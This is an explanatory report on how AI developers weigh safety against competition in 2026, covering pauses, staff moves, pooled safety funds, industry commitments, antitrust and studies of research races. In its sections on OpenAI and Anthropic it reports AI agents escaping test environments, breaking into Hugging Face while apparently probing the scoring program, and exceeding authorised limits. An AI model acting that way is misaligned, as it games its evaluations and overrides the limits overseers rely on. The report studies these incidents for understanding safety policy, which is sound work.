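Both accounts could be true, because a company can spend most of its computing power on long-term research into language models and still refuse small requests from other teams. Much alignment research studies language models, so safety researchers may not have been among those refused. The case is better evidence of how quickly a rival's success can change a company's priorities, as happens in the models of competition where developers watch each other and respond.

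### Anthropic withdraws its promise to pause

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, first published in 2023, committed the company to stop training more capable models if its safety measures were not ready. The version that took effect on 24 February 2026 dropped that commitment. Semafor reported at the time that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. The new policy added public plans for safety work and regular reports on risk.

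Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, told TIME that promises by one company made little sense while competitors were "blazing ahead". In its policy, the company argues that if careful developers stopped while others continued, the least careful would set the pace and the careful ones could no longer do useful safety research.

In Fudenberg and Koh's model, two firms can both prefer that everyone slow down even though neither gains by slowing down alone. Anthropic described its situation similarly, but it also assumes that it is more careful than the companies that would overtake it and that staying near the front lets it make AI safer. A company that cared only about market share would also have reason to make this argument.

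Dropping the promise made Anthropic's future behaviour harder to predict, though it did not by itself reduce any safety work. Predictability matters if a firm's commitment to go slowly can persuade others to slow down too.

In the same month, Anthropic began withholding a model called Mythos, and it continued to do so from February to June, according to *Same Song, New Ticker*, a critical blog post by Tech Trenches. In October, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, estimated that the company had probably lost "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead" as a result. If he is right, Anthropic gave up part of its lead just as it withdrew the promise that could have required it to do so.

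### OpenAI after the attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, while OpenAI was testing how well its AI agents could carry out cyberattacks, a swarm of them escaped from the test environment and broke into Hugging Face. According to the Hindustan Times' *Selling shares, warning humanity of existential risk*, the agents used previously unknown software flaws while looking for answers to the test. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, later concluded that the agents seemed to be trying mainly to learn how the scoring program worked.

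OpenAI immediately stopped running its most advanced models in research clusters wherever they could execute code or use tools with internet access, and checked each workload before allowing it to resume. It also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. Its largest planned reinforcement learning run stayed on hold until 28 August. OpenAI reportedly moved a quarter of its engineers to security work.

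Tests of Astra gave a second reason for caution. On 7 August, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out "critical" cyber capabilities in the model, Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reports. The Preparedness Framework, OpenAI's own safety rules, then required it to slow Astra's development until the right safeguards were in place. OpenAI stressed that Astra had played no part in the attack on Hugging Face.

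The controls on Astra therefore came before any known accident with that model. They also came less than a month after OpenAI's other agents attacked a real company, so it is hard to know whether OpenAI would have applied its rules as strictly without the attack. OpenAI began releasing Astra to selected customers on 3 September, less than four weeks after the warning.

On 20 September, an OpenAI model in training got limited access to the internet because DNS, the system that matches website names to numerical addresses, was misconfigured. OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models for 11 days, according to *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, a summary of OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* by the Chinese technology site IT之家. OpenAI has since built a "control room" that can stop a research workload from producing further output within 35 seconds of an order. The company also expects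 its stricter requirements for evidence of safe behaviour to slow releases.

Later that month, OpenAI shelved the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned for October. Reuters, citing The Wall Street Journal, said the model had not reliably stayed within its authorised limits in internal tests. Giving up a planned launch is a bigger sacrifice than pausing training without changing the launch date.

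OpenAI stopped its most advanced training runs twice in two months, which a company that cared only about speed would probably not have done. But self-interest can explain much of what OpenAI did, because an agent that attacks outsiders can bring lawsuits and regulation, and an agent that exceeds its permissions is a poor product.

OpenAI's account also shows that, before the attack, its monitoring concentrated on the uses it considered most dangerous and did not cover every training run or other use of a model with tools. OpenAI now requires much wider coverage, so by its own later standard it seems to have invested too little in monitoring. The earlier decision may still have been reasonable, because the attack gave OpenAI new information. But the agents needed only one route out of the test environment, so a company that expected such an attack would have had good reason to monitor more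 agents.

### Anthropic moves its product engineers

In July, Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which its agents had taken unauthorised actions during cybersecurity tests. In one, an outside company had misconfigured the test environment, leaving it open to the internet. According to Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions*, Anthropic then paused outside cybersecurity tests of unreleased models and briefly paused its own tests. For several weeks, it also stopped training those models in the riskier reinforcement learning environments (simulated settings where a model practises tasks).

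Anthropic moved around 150 product engineers to its security, reliability and privacy teams, and product teams stopped developing new features. It also gave security and safeguards work to researchers who normally handled pre-training, the first stage of a model's training. Each reassigned team had to meet security criteria before returning to its usual work. By the end of August, Anthropic had resumed most of its reinforcement learning, although some high-risk environments still needed a manual review or better monitoring.

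Much of what the company gave up in this response was product work. The pause in training also delayed stronger AI models, which are an advantage in Gan's model of how a company divides its computing power, but transferring product engineers probably did much less to slow the next AI model.

### The training run that moved to January

Amodei announced in his 30 November 2026 essay *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that Anthropic had put off pre-training its next model from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks. According to ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026), Amodei said that no particular incident or concern had prompted the delay, and that Anthropic would extend it if safety progress by January was not good enough.

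Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that Anthropic had already moved dozens of technical staff to alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards, mostly from teams that train and run its models. It was now moving more than 100 others, including some senior technical leaders. Anthropic had found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems and built highly restricted computing clusters for its most sensitive models. It had also begun to check whether major new training methods would make models harder to monitor, before deciding whether to adopt them.

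Anthropic gave up more capability work for these transfers than for the summer's, because many of the people came from teams that build stronger models. The new group of more than 100 is large compared with Glass.ai's disputed count of 119 safety staff at Anthropic.

Amodei called six weeks a substantial delay because the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. If a company is three months ahead, six weeks is almost half its lead. But the delay sets the company back less if it can use the time to improve the planned training run, or if the old schedule would have slipped anyway.

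Outsiders can't check either possibility because, as Tech Trenches points out, nobody outside Anthropic saw the original November date or will see when pre-training starts. The delay was probably the same one of more than a month that Anthropic had reported to investors in October. Because false statements to investors can bring legal penalties, that report makes it more credible that some delay took place, but it doesn't establish the delay's length or cause.

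The prospectus gives protection against theft as the reason, and the essay adds alignment. Both help the public. Security does so because a thief could misuse a powerful model, but a stolen model could also help a rival catch up, so even a company that ignored the public would have reason to secure its models.

Amodei said that no incident prompted the delay, but Anthropic and OpenAI had both spent the previous four months dealing with agents that broke their limits. The decision may have been a response to that experience even if no single incident triggered it.

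### A two-week wait before models help build their successors

Anthropic also announced an experiment. After it trains a model more capable than any before it, it will wait 14 days before using that model for research meant to make future models more capable. During the wait, staff can use the model for safety, alignment and security work once Anthropic clears it for internal use. Amodei wants a law requiring a wait of 60 to 90 days.

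Capability teams can still use the previous model during the wait, so the progress they lose depends on how much better the new model is at research. If the new model makes capability research 10 percent faster, the company loses about 1.3 days of progress in a 14-day wait and about eight in a 90-day wait. If the new model makes research twice as fast, the company loses seven days and 45 days. METR spent almost three months inside Anthropic and estimated that the company's models were improving at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, probably in large part because of help from AI. If that help keeps growing, a 14-day wait will mean more lost progress.

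For two weeks, safety researchers also have a better tool than their colleagues in capability research. That could help with the problem described earlier, that automated research may speed up safety work less than capability work.

However, Anthropic decides which research counts as safety work, and some of that research also improves capabilities. Work on making a model follow instructions more reliably, for example, could go ahead during the wait and still lead to a more capable successor. Tech Trenches notes that the essay contains no mention of anyone checking which jobs use the new model or publishing a record of them.

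### What Anthropic told investors

Anthropic's prospectus presents safety as both a cost and a commercial advantage. *Anthropic warns AI may pose 'existential risks to humanity' in IPO filing* (Wang and Soni, 2026) describes an earlier draft, which calls safety work "resource-intensive", with unclear returns, and says Anthropic must divide limited funds among computing power, expensive researchers and safety. The draft gives no figure for safety spending, though Anthropic had said that about 6 percent of its computing power for AI research went to safety in a sample week in July.

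According to the draft, new models drive customers' use of Anthropic's products and therefore its revenue, and frequent, overlapping releases are "inherent to remaining at the frontier". But Anthropic also tells investors it expects the market to reward reliable and trustworthy systems. The race models would predict the first statement and the reputation models the second. The draft doesn't estimate which effect is larger.

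In the version it filed in October, Anthropic also warned that safety measures could slow its progress relative to competitors and reduce its revenue. Mowshowitz interprets the filing to mean that Anthropic will admit outside evaluators on its own, but that the rest of its plan for slowing development depends on the whole industry taking part. In his reading, Anthropic's core business plan is to use AI to build better AI, and the company says it will lose to rivals if that plan fails. A month later, Amodei announced two steps Anthropic was taking alone. The business plan can accommodate a six-week delay and a 14-day wait, but not a long pause.

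Money may not be the main limit on safety work. Mowshowitz says Anthropic had $131 billion on hand, although it had also committed to spending roughly $800 billion on computing power. Experienced researchers, chips and time are harder to get quickly, which may explain why the company moved existing staff in 2026 instead of only hiring more.

Outside shareholders also have little power to make Anthropic cut its safety work. A company controlled by the founders holds 50.1 percent of the votes on most stockholder matters, according to the cover pages of Anthropic's prospectus. A separate trust, whose members have no financial interest in Anthropic, can generally elect a majority of the directors. Competition can still put pressure on Anthropic through its customers. Two of them supplied nearly a quarter of its revenue in 2025 and have no long-term contracts, according to the Los Angeles Times'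 *Anthropic warns of AI's 'existential risk' to humans in its IPO filing* (2026).

Anthropic's prospectus also includes a warning that a serious incident at any leading developer could damage the whole industry's reputation and bring "sweeping regulatory responses", according to Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI*. That gives Anthropic a financial reason to want its rivals to be safe, and perhaps to share safety findings with them.

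Companies use the risk section of a prospectus to protect themselves from lawsuits, so they list many dangers they don't expect to happen. In CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*, Jay Ritter, who studies share offerings at the University of Florida, notes that long lists of risks are common. Anthropic's warnings show that its lawyers thought safety could put it at a disadvantage against rivals, but they give little evidence of how likely that is or how much safety work the company has avoided as a result.

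### What rivals did

A company that slows down takes a bigger risk if its rivals continue at full speed. *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), a partisan Freedom Bunker article hostile to Anthropic's proposals, reports that Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November. Google released these models despite OpenAI's pauses and Anthropic's first essay in September. The releases don't show how Google responded to the January delay, because Amodei announced it only on 30 November.

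Meta's position was more mixed than the title of PYMNTS's *OpenAI Slams the Brakes as Meta Floors the Gas* suggests. Its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, implied in September that the industry didn't need to slow down together, but he also said Meta had delayed a model from its Muse series over safety and security concerns, according to ETV Bharat.

On 30 November, OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* also called for shared limits. Free Press Journal's *ChatGPT Turns 4* reports that the company said its September pause had put it at a real competitive disadvantage, and that it often makes safety decisions without knowing whether other developers follow comparable standards. OpenAI argued that common standards would keep more cautious companies from falling behind. Altman had said in August, in The Tribune's *OpenAI pauses frontier reinforcement learning*, that the whole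 field will have to coordinate on safety standards but that OpenAI "will act unilaterally in the meantime".

OpenAI and Anthropic both paused training in the summer, but this is weak evidence that either was responding to the other's restraint. Each had just had accidents with its own agents, which would have given it a reason to stop regardless of what the other did.

Critics see a commercial motive in the calls for legislation. Brivael Le Pogam, who co-founded an AI video company called Argil, argues that regulating leading developers would let those with large legal teams write the rules and keep others out. Tech Trenches argues that a newly listed company that raised $81 billion can afford government tests and waiting periods more easily than a smaller one trying to catch up.

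This motive could help explain why Anthropic wants a law, but it explains the delay less well, because a six-week delay by Anthropic alone burdens no one else. The proposed wait of 60 to 90 days would also be more than four times as long as the one Anthropic has adopted. But the company's lobbying has been less ambitious than the essay. Tech Trenches describes a draft bill that Anthropic had promoted in Washington, under which only the Commerce Department could ask a judge to halt a model, and only over an imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage or of more than 50 people killed or seriously injured.

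Amodei also claims that responsible behaviour can spread through competition for staff. He says many recruits choose Anthropic because of a particular safety practice, and he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. Those companies, he says, then become more interested in the practice. Mowshowitz, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, likes the idea but suspects that some recruits name a safety practice because they think Anthropic wants to hear it. If the effect is real, it gives companies a reason to adopt practices that recruits can see, even when customers don't notice them.

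### Did the incidents cost the companies anything?

Anthropic's revenue rose in the third quarter of 2026, when it disclosed its incidents, although the companies should have lost business after July if customers punish accidents. Mowshowitz gives revenue of $16.8 billion for that quarter, 45 percent more than in the second. Combined with the first-half revenue of $16.3 billion that The Indian Express reported, this implies about $4.7 billion in the first quarter and $11.6 billion in the second. Growth therefore slowed from almost 150 percent in the second quarter to 45 percent in the third.

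The slowdown has several other possible causes. Mowshowitz points out that customers disliked some of Anthropic's new models, that OpenAI's Astra was impressive, that demand may be lower in summer, and that there were problems with how long Anthropic keeps users' data from its Fable model. Growth of 150 percent in three months would have been hard to repeat anyway. If revenue would otherwise have grown by 60 percent, the third-quarter shortfall was about $1.7 billion, but nobody has published a reliable estimate of revenue without the incidents.

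OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face on a large scale, yet Mowshowitz thinks Anthropic struggled relative to OpenAI in the same quarter. This comparison doesn't suggest that customers punished OpenAI for having the more serious accident. They may have cared more about the quality of each company's models than about its safety record. The incidents may also have made customers warier of both companies, which comparing the two wouldn't show.

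Investors didn't obviously punish the companies either. Anthropic sought a valuation of about $2 trillion in its share offering, compared with $965 billion in its previous private funding round. A rapidly growing company's value can rise even if it loses some trust, so the valuation might have been higher without the incidents. Neither company's shares traded publicly in July, so researchers can't use daily share prices to measure investors' reaction to the news.

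Investors' reaction to the January delay is hard to interpret. Anthropic's shares rose 15.9 percent on 30 November, the day Amodei announced the delay in an essay. Tech Trenches notes that the index provider MSCI was adding Anthropic to its global indexes at the end of that day, which forced some funds to buy the shares. The price had already risen about 7 percent in the morning. Even if investors were reacting to the essay, they may have liked the prospect of a law that would burden smaller competitors more than they liked the safety work. Still, the rise suggests they did not see a six-week delay as a serious loss.

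Responding to safety risks may have set OpenAI back more clearly. It had filed confidentially for a share offering in June, but the Los Angeles Times reports that Altman signalled it would not go ahead amid growing safety risks. That postpones a large source of money, although the company could have had other reasons to wait. Its pauses also delayed research, and it earned nothing from the October launch of GPT-6.1 Astra, which it cancelled. OpenAI would have faced these setbacks even if no customer had left.

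Customers who want to punish a company for an accident need a safer competitor to switch to. A business choosing between OpenAI and Anthropic in August 2026 would have found recent incidents at both.

### Before an accident and after one

The decisions differ in when the companies made them, and in how much the work could help other developers:

| Decision | Timing | Use to other developers |
|---|---|---|
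| OpenAI's Superalignment team | Before the 2026 incidents | High, when the team published its research |
| Anthropic's delay in releasing Mythos | Before companies disclosed the July incidents | Low |
| OpenAI's controls on Astra | After the Hugging Face attack, but before any known accident with Astra | Some, if OpenAI publishes enough detail |
| OpenAI's training pauses and Anthropic's summer pauses | Mostly after accidents | Low, apart from the lessons the companies published |
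| Shelving GPT-6.1 Astra | After internal tests, before release | Low |
| Anthropic's six-week delay and staff moves | After months of incidents, before training the new model | Some, if it publishes its alignment research |

The clearest example of shared safety work is the Superalignment team, which reportedly received far less than OpenAI had promised. Most of the work in 2026 protected the companies' own models, networks and test environments, though it also made outsiders like Hugging Face safer. This is roughly what we would expect from Tsoy's model.

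The investigations of the July attack are a partial exception. OpenAI published a report on what went wrong, and two independent organisations published their own analyses. Other developers can use these reports to fix similar weaknesses before their agents find them. OpenAI needed to investigate anyway, so sharing the results had relatively little downside for the company beyond some embarrassment.

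An accident also makes a risk easier for leaders to see. After July, a team asking for wider monitoring could point to a real attack instead of a possible one, and the managers who paused training had an obvious problem to fix. An AI company that moves staff to safety only after something goes wrong would be showing the same preference for fixing problems over preventing them that Repenning and Sterman observed.

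Anthropic's delay of Mythos and OpenAI's controls on Astra show that the companies can sometimes act on test warnings. Tests are most useful for dangers that a finished or nearly finished model already presents. They are less useful to a team trying to justify spending years on problems no current model has.

In the summer, Anthropic moved product engineers to security work, and their teams could return to their previous work once they met the security criteria. This approach is sensible for closing known gaps. Alignment research for successor systems has no comparable endpoint, so it needs people and chips that stay assigned to it after the current models have passed their tests.

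## Safety work that developers fund or do together

Competing developers can reduce free-riding by splitting the cost of research that all of them can use. Since 2023, they have shared some of this cost through two funds for outside researchers. They have also published methods, tested each other's models and made public commitments, but most of these commitments add no money for shared research.

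### Two pooled funds

Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI started the AI Safety Fund with philanthropic donors in October 2023. The fund has had more than $10 million to spend on research outside the companies, according to *AI Safety Fund* by the Frontier Model Forum, a nonprofit through which leading developers cooperate on safety.

The fund has made two rounds of grants. The Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees* reports that 11 recipients shared more than $5 million in the second round, in December 2025. Apollo Research, for example, received money to build monitors that detect scheming by AI agents. The awards came about a year after the fund invited proposals, which is a long time when companies replace their models every few months.

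The Meridian Institute ran the fund independently until it announced in June 2025 that it was closing. The Forum now manages the money itself and plans to spend what remains on narrow projects that address urgent problems. Researchers who test AI models may hesitate to publish embarrassing results about companies that help fund them, and an independent manager gave them some protection.

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, launched a larger fund called the Alignment Project in July 2025 with over £15 million. Amazon's cloud business offered up to £5 million in computing credits. CIFAR, a Canadian research organisation, offered up to $1 million for work in Canada. Anthropic was also an early backer. OpenAI and Microsoft joined in February 2026, when the total reached £27 million, including £5.6 million from OpenAI.

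The UK AI Security Institute's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research* reports that more than 800 people or teams applied for funding. The institute shortlisted 101 and funded 60, in fields from mathematics to economics. One team is studying how to make the result of training a model more predictable. The institute promised another round for summer 2026, but applications are now closed and a similar programme is unlikely in 2026, according to its page on *The Alignment Project*. The institute still expects to offer other academic grants.

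### How large the funds are

OpenAI's investigation of the attack on Hugging Face used an estimated $4 million to $15 million of computing power, so it may have cost about as much as the AI Safety Fund has had to spend in three years. But OpenAI had urgent legal and commercial reasons to investigate, and most of the fund's recipients are universities and small organisations, where the same money may pay for more work.

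The Alignment Project's £27 million is about $35 million at $1.30 to the pound. Anthropic spent that much on computing and infrastructure every 17 hours in the first half of 2026. The comparison shows that developers could afford a bigger fund, but Anthropic's figure includes the cost of serving customers and isn't a safety budget. The comparison also leaves out research that companies do themselves and publish.

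The shortlist is better evidence of whether the Alignment Project was too small. The institute turned down 41 proposals that had passed its first review. At the average grant of about £450,000, funding them all would have cost another £18 million. If the weakest projects it funded were clearly worth the money, some of the 41 probably were too. But the reviewers may have rejected them because they were weak.

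Google, Meta and xAI are not on the Alignment Project's list of funders, though they can use whatever its researchers publish. This could be free-riding, or the companies may prefer to fund and publish their own research. Google also helped fund the AI Safety Fund.

### What companies publish and what they keep

A company can gain from giving away its safety work. Publishing attracts researchers who want others to use their results. If rivals adopt the company's tests, it has an advantage because its staff already know how to pass them. And if an accident at any company would damage the whole industry, it also benefits when its rivals are safer.

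These gains help explain why Anthropic released the software for its automated alignment researchers. Developers also write some guidance together. The Forum has drafted a shared framework on jailbreaks (ways of getting a model to ignore its safeguards) and invited public comments until 21 December 2026.

Companies usually keep secret their training data, the details of their training methods and the abilities of unreleased models. Some of this information would help rivals catch up, and some, such as a full description of an unfixed security fault, would also help attackers.

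In March 2025, the Frontier Model Forum announced an agreement under which its members, which that year were Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, can exchange information about safety. Felstead (2025) notes in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* that very few details of how the exchange works are public. Sharing only among members keeps secrets from attackers and gives other developers a reason to join, but developers outside the group, such as xAI that year, can't learn from the members' mistakes.

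The accidents of 2026 suggest that such exchanges could be useful. Nolan reports in *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* (2026) that OpenAI and Anthropic gave similar explanations for their agents' behaviour, both pointing to problems in reinforcement learning. Each company then built its own system to catch agents trying to escape a test. Some duplication was unavoidable because the companies' computer systems differ, but a common design might have saved them both time.

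### Testing a rival's models

In 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each ran their own internal safety tests on the other's models and published the results. Such an exchange is useful mainly because two companies may overlook different faults. Suppose each company's tests miss 30 percent of serious faults. Together, the two sets of tests would miss only 9 percent if the misses are unrelated, but still 30 percent if both sets miss the same faults.

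The exchange covered only models already released to the public, which Felstead regards as a possible shortcoming. Any fault the tests found could already have harmed customers. Testing before release would be more useful, but it would show a rival what the company was about to sell. An outside evaluator could test several companies' unreleased models without passing on their secrets.

### Letters, pledges and an accord

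On 28 July 2026, 1,134 employees of leading AI companies published a letter, "Pacing the Frontier". They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop ways of controlling the pace of automated AI development, according to The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*. The signatories included Amodei and Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that Anthropic and OpenAI endorsed the letter within hours, and that Altman said OpenAI had helped with its wording.

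The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* points out that the letter does not call for a pause. A company could endorse it without changing its plans, so the letter is stronger evidence that many employees fear a race than that their employers will make sacrifices to avoid one.

In September, Amodei pledged that Anthropic would let independent evaluators work inside the company, and Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same, according to the news agency ANI. METR then spent almost three months at Anthropic. An evaluator inside a company can check claims that outsiders have to take on trust, and can warn other developers about common problems. But the company can limit what the evaluator publishes.

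The White House Accord on Super Intelligence followed on 29 September. Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and xAI agreed to internal controls and outside audits of their safety work. Mint's *Sam Altman joins OpenAI’s chief scientist Jakub Pachocki* reports that President Trump called the accord "morally binding", but that it is not legally enforceable. The commitments mainly cover each company's own safety work, though Altman says the signatories also agreed to establish standards and best practices.

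In November, Pachocki proposed common limits on how capable models can become until developers are better able to monitor them. Of these four commitments, only his would slow anyone down:

| Commitment | Does it fund shared work? | Does it require private work? | Does it limit speed? | What enforces it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Pacing the Frontier" letter | No, but it asks governments to support some | No | No | Nothing |
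| Embedded-evaluator pledges | No, though evaluators may publish useful findings | Yes, companies must give access | No | Each company's concern for its reputation |
| White House Accord | No | Yes, controls and audits | No | Public and political pressure |
| Pachocki's proposal | No, but it would make monitoring research more valuable | Yes, before a developer passes a limit | Yes, if developers adopt it | Nothing so far |

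### A limit based on perplexity

Pachocki wants to base the limits partly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts the next token. OpenAI published the logarithm of its own models' perplexity on a sample of company code kept out of training. The score fell from about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 to 0.91 for GPT-4 and about 0.76 for a recent model that solved open problems in mathematics, according to the Hindustan Times' *OpenAI reveals internal pretraining metrics, wants an AI speed limit*. If these are natural logarithms, as is usual, the typical probability assigned to the correct next token rose from about 37 to 47 percent.

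Publishing the scores put OpenAI at a disadvantage by giving rivals a clearer view of its progress. It could also help OpenAI if the industry adopts a measure that its staff already use. Microsoft soon reported a score of 0.819 for one of its own models, as Mowshowitz describes in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*. Microsoft could do this because OpenAI let it use the same test data and both companies divide text into tokens the same way.

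Other companies' scores may not be comparable. Suppose two models predict the same file equally well, but one company's software divides it into 1,000 tokens and the other's into 800. If the first model scores 0.80, the second scores 1.00, because the same total error is spread over fewer tokens. Mustafa Suleyman, Microsoft's AI chief, suggests measuring the error per byte of text instead. Developers would still need a common test file.

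Perplexity also doesn't measure progress made after the first stage of training. Mowshowitz notes that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 have similar scores on OpenAI's graph, although OpenAI released them almost three years apart. A limit just below GPT-4's score would have done little to slow the improvement between the two models. This may be why Pachocki would combine perplexity with other measurements.

A limit also gives developers a reason to make their models look weaker than they are. A developer that chose its own test could use text unlike its training data, or submit an early version of a model. To prevent this, an independent body would have to choose the text and check which version it was testing.

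In *OpenAI's chief scientist proposes industry limits on AI development* (2026), do Rosario notes that Pachocki has not said where the first limit should be or when it should start. Pachocki says progress such as a successor to today's tools for monitoring models' written reasoning could let developers continue. OpenAI wants the test for passing the first limit to focus on how well people can monitor a model.

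The effect on shared work would depend on who may pass the limit. If each company can continue as soon as its own monitoring is good enough, the first to succeed gets a lead and has a reason to keep its method secret. If no company can continue until all of them have good monitoring, they have a reason to share methods but also a reason to wait for someone else to pay for the research. A rule could reward both research and sharing by giving a short head start to a company that publishes a working method.

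### What antitrust law allows

US antitrust law forbids agreements between competitors that unreasonably restrict trade. Courts usually treat agreements to fix prices, divide markets or limit output as illegal whatever their purpose. They judge most other agreements by weighing the benefits to competition against the harm. Felstead thinks that sharing incident reports and testing each other's models would probably be legal under this test, but that fear of an investigation may still discourage companies from doing either.

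An agreement to slow down carries more risk because it limits output. Felstead applies the law to four ways of pausing that Alaga and Schuett proposed in 2023:

- If a company pauses by its own choice, it has made no agreement with a rival, so there is little risk.
- If companies sign a contract to pause whenever one of their models fails a safety test, the risk is considerable.
- If each company instead promises a shared auditor that it will pause when any company's model fails, a court could still see a joint limit on output. Independent auditors and objective tests would give the companies a better defence.
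- If a law requires the pause, obeying it does not violate antitrust law.

Pachocki's limits could resemble the second case if companies adopted them by contract. So could the promise in OpenAI's charter to stop competing with and start helping a safety-conscious project that is close to building AGI. OpenAI hasn't defined such a project precisely, so it is hard to say when the promise would apply. In asking for a "lawful, verifiable, effective mechanism" for pacing, a request Nolan quotes, Anthropic recognises that good intentions are not enough.

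Congress could remove some of the uncertainty. The National Cooperative Research and Production Act already requires courts to weigh the benefits of joint research, and it limits antitrust damages against registered projects to the actual loss instead of three times that amount. Felstead suggests extending the act to temporary safety pauses. Congress could also exempt the sharing of information about AI risks from antitrust law, as it did for cybersecurity threats in 2015.

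Companies can also ask the Justice Department whether it would challenge a specific plan. Felstead suggests they may fear that an unclear answer would leave them worse off. Even a favourable answer would not stop customers or rivals from suing.

Antitrust law helps explain why developers have no joint agreement to pause, but much less about the size of the pooled funds, since paying a university to study alignment does not limit any developer's output.

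### Who should pay for shared work

Governments could pay part of the cost when companies fund shared research, charge every developer a levy, pay for the research themselves or make rules that all developers must follow. These methods remove different obstacles:

| Method | Free-riding | Antitrust risk | Secrecy | Verification |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Matching funds | Reduces it | Low if companies give separately | Remains | Auditors can check spending |
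| Levy | Removes it among companies that must pay | Low, because the law sets the payment | Remains | Easy if the levy uses audited accounts |
| Public funding | Companies no longer need to contribute, but countries can still free-ride | Low | Remains unless companies must give access | Funders can check the research |
| Mandatory rules | Remove it for the work they require | Removed for what the law requires | Can force disclosure | Need inspectors |

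Project A from the earlier example costs 1 and gives each of four firms a gain of 0.4. If a government pays 70 percent of the cost, one firm can pay the remaining 0.3 for a net gain of 0.1. But its three rivals each gain 0.4 without paying, so the firm falls 0.3 behind them. Matching funds may therefore not persuade a company that cares mostly about its rank to fund the project.

A levy avoids this problem, because each firm pays 0.25 and none falls behind. The levy could also fund project B, which brings each firm only 0.2 but is worth much more to the public. Each firm would lose 0.05 on project B, so the firms would have reason to oppose using the levy for it.

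Even a small levy could raise a lot compared with existing safety funds. A levy of 0.1 percent on Anthropic's spending on computing and infrastructure in the first half of 2026 would have raised about $9 million, almost as much as the AI Safety Fund's $10 million. But a company might respond by cutting safety research it already publishes. The government could prevent some of this by reducing the levy for companies that publish useful safety research, though officials would then have to decide what counts as useful.

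Public funding could pay for project B without charging the firms, but it doesn't give researchers access to the newest models, and it can stop when priorities change. The Alignment Project has had no second round, which shows that researchers can't count on annual grants even when companies, charities and several governments have contributed.

Rules can require companies to share information that money can't buy, such as accident reports. The US government already has the power to stop some releases. Anthropic suspended its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models for several weeks in 2026 to comply with export controls, according to Fortune (2026). But stopping one company's models is easier than checking that every developer in several countries obeys the same limit.

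A rule that makes companies publish all their safety findings could discourage some safety research. Suppose a method would cost a company 1 to develop and bring it 1.2 if kept secret, partly because customers would prefer its product. If the company had to publish the method and then gained only 0.4, it would not do the research. Compulsory sharing works better for information that companies produce anyway, such as accident reports and the results of required tests, but new research that everyone can use still needs funding.

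## Field studies from other industries

Economists have measured how people in other industries respond to races, slow payoffs, damaged reputations and shared dangers. These studies cover real decisions, usually with more at stake than in the laboratory experiments. But researchers can rarely assign competition at random, so they have to rule out other explanations for what they find.

### Races to publish protein structures

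Structural biologists work out the three-dimensional structures of proteins, which other scientists use to understand diseases and design drugs. The first team to publish a structure gets the most credit. Teams deposit their structures in a public archive, the Protein Data Bank, along with measures of how well each fits the experimental data.

Hill and Stein (2025), in *Race to the Bottom*, used these measures to test whether competition lowers the quality of research. They predicted how many citations each of 20,434 structures would attract, using facts scientists could have known before starting, such as which organism the protein came from. They compared promising proteins, at the 90th percentile of predicted citations, with unpromising ones at the 10th.

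University and company laboratories were about 60 percent more likely to race each other to determine the structures of promising proteins than those of unpromising ones. They finished the promising structures about two and a half months sooner than the unpromising ones, which typically took 1.8 years, but the quality was 0.7 standard deviations lower.

When Hill and Stein allowed for the size of each structure, which is a good guide to its difficulty, the gap in quality shrank by only about a tenth, so the difficulty of promising proteins seems to explain little of it. The same scientists also did worse work on promising proteins than on their other projects, so careless scientists choosing the promising ones can't explain the gap either.

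In the most direct comparison, structures that two teams raced to publish were hardly worse than the rest. Hill and Stein argue that scientists rush when they fear a rival, whether or not one exists, so actual races are a poor measure of the pressure scientists felt. This is plausible, but it means their finding depends on less direct comparisons.

### Scientists with less to gain from being first

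The most useful of these comparisons involves structural genomics groups, whose publicly funded scientists try to map as many kinds of protein as possible. They published papers on only 19 percent of their structures, compared with 83 percent for other laboratories, so they had less reason to worry about being first. Hill and Stein's estimates imply these differences between promising and unpromising proteins:

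| Who did the work | Time spent on promising proteins | Quality of promising proteins |
|---|---|---|
| University and company laboratories | 2.5 months less | 0.65 standard deviations lower |
| Structural genomics groups | 1.8 months more | 0.26 standard deviations lower |
| Difference between them | 4.3 months less | 0.39 standard deviations lower |

If promising proteins are harder in some way Hill and Stein couldn't measure, both groups should have had the same difficulty, so only the last row shows the effect of competition. If the structural genomics groups also cared somewhat about being first, the true effect is larger than that row shows. For the least promising proteins, where there was little to gain, the two groups did about equally good work.

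Weaker rewards for being first did not make science slower overall. The structural genomics groups took an average of 0.6 years from collecting their data to depositing a structure, while the other laboratories took 1.7 years, partly because they usually waited until they had a paper ready.

Hill and Stein also ran a survey experiment, asking 309 structural biologists to imagine a project and telling some of them that a rival was probably working on it too. Those who expected a rival planned to finish in 11 months instead of 17. They also planned slightly fewer checks, scoring 3.4 percent lower on an index of six kinds of check, such as repeating key experiments. Only about one in ten of the biologists contacted gave complete answers, and people may not admit how many checks they would skip.

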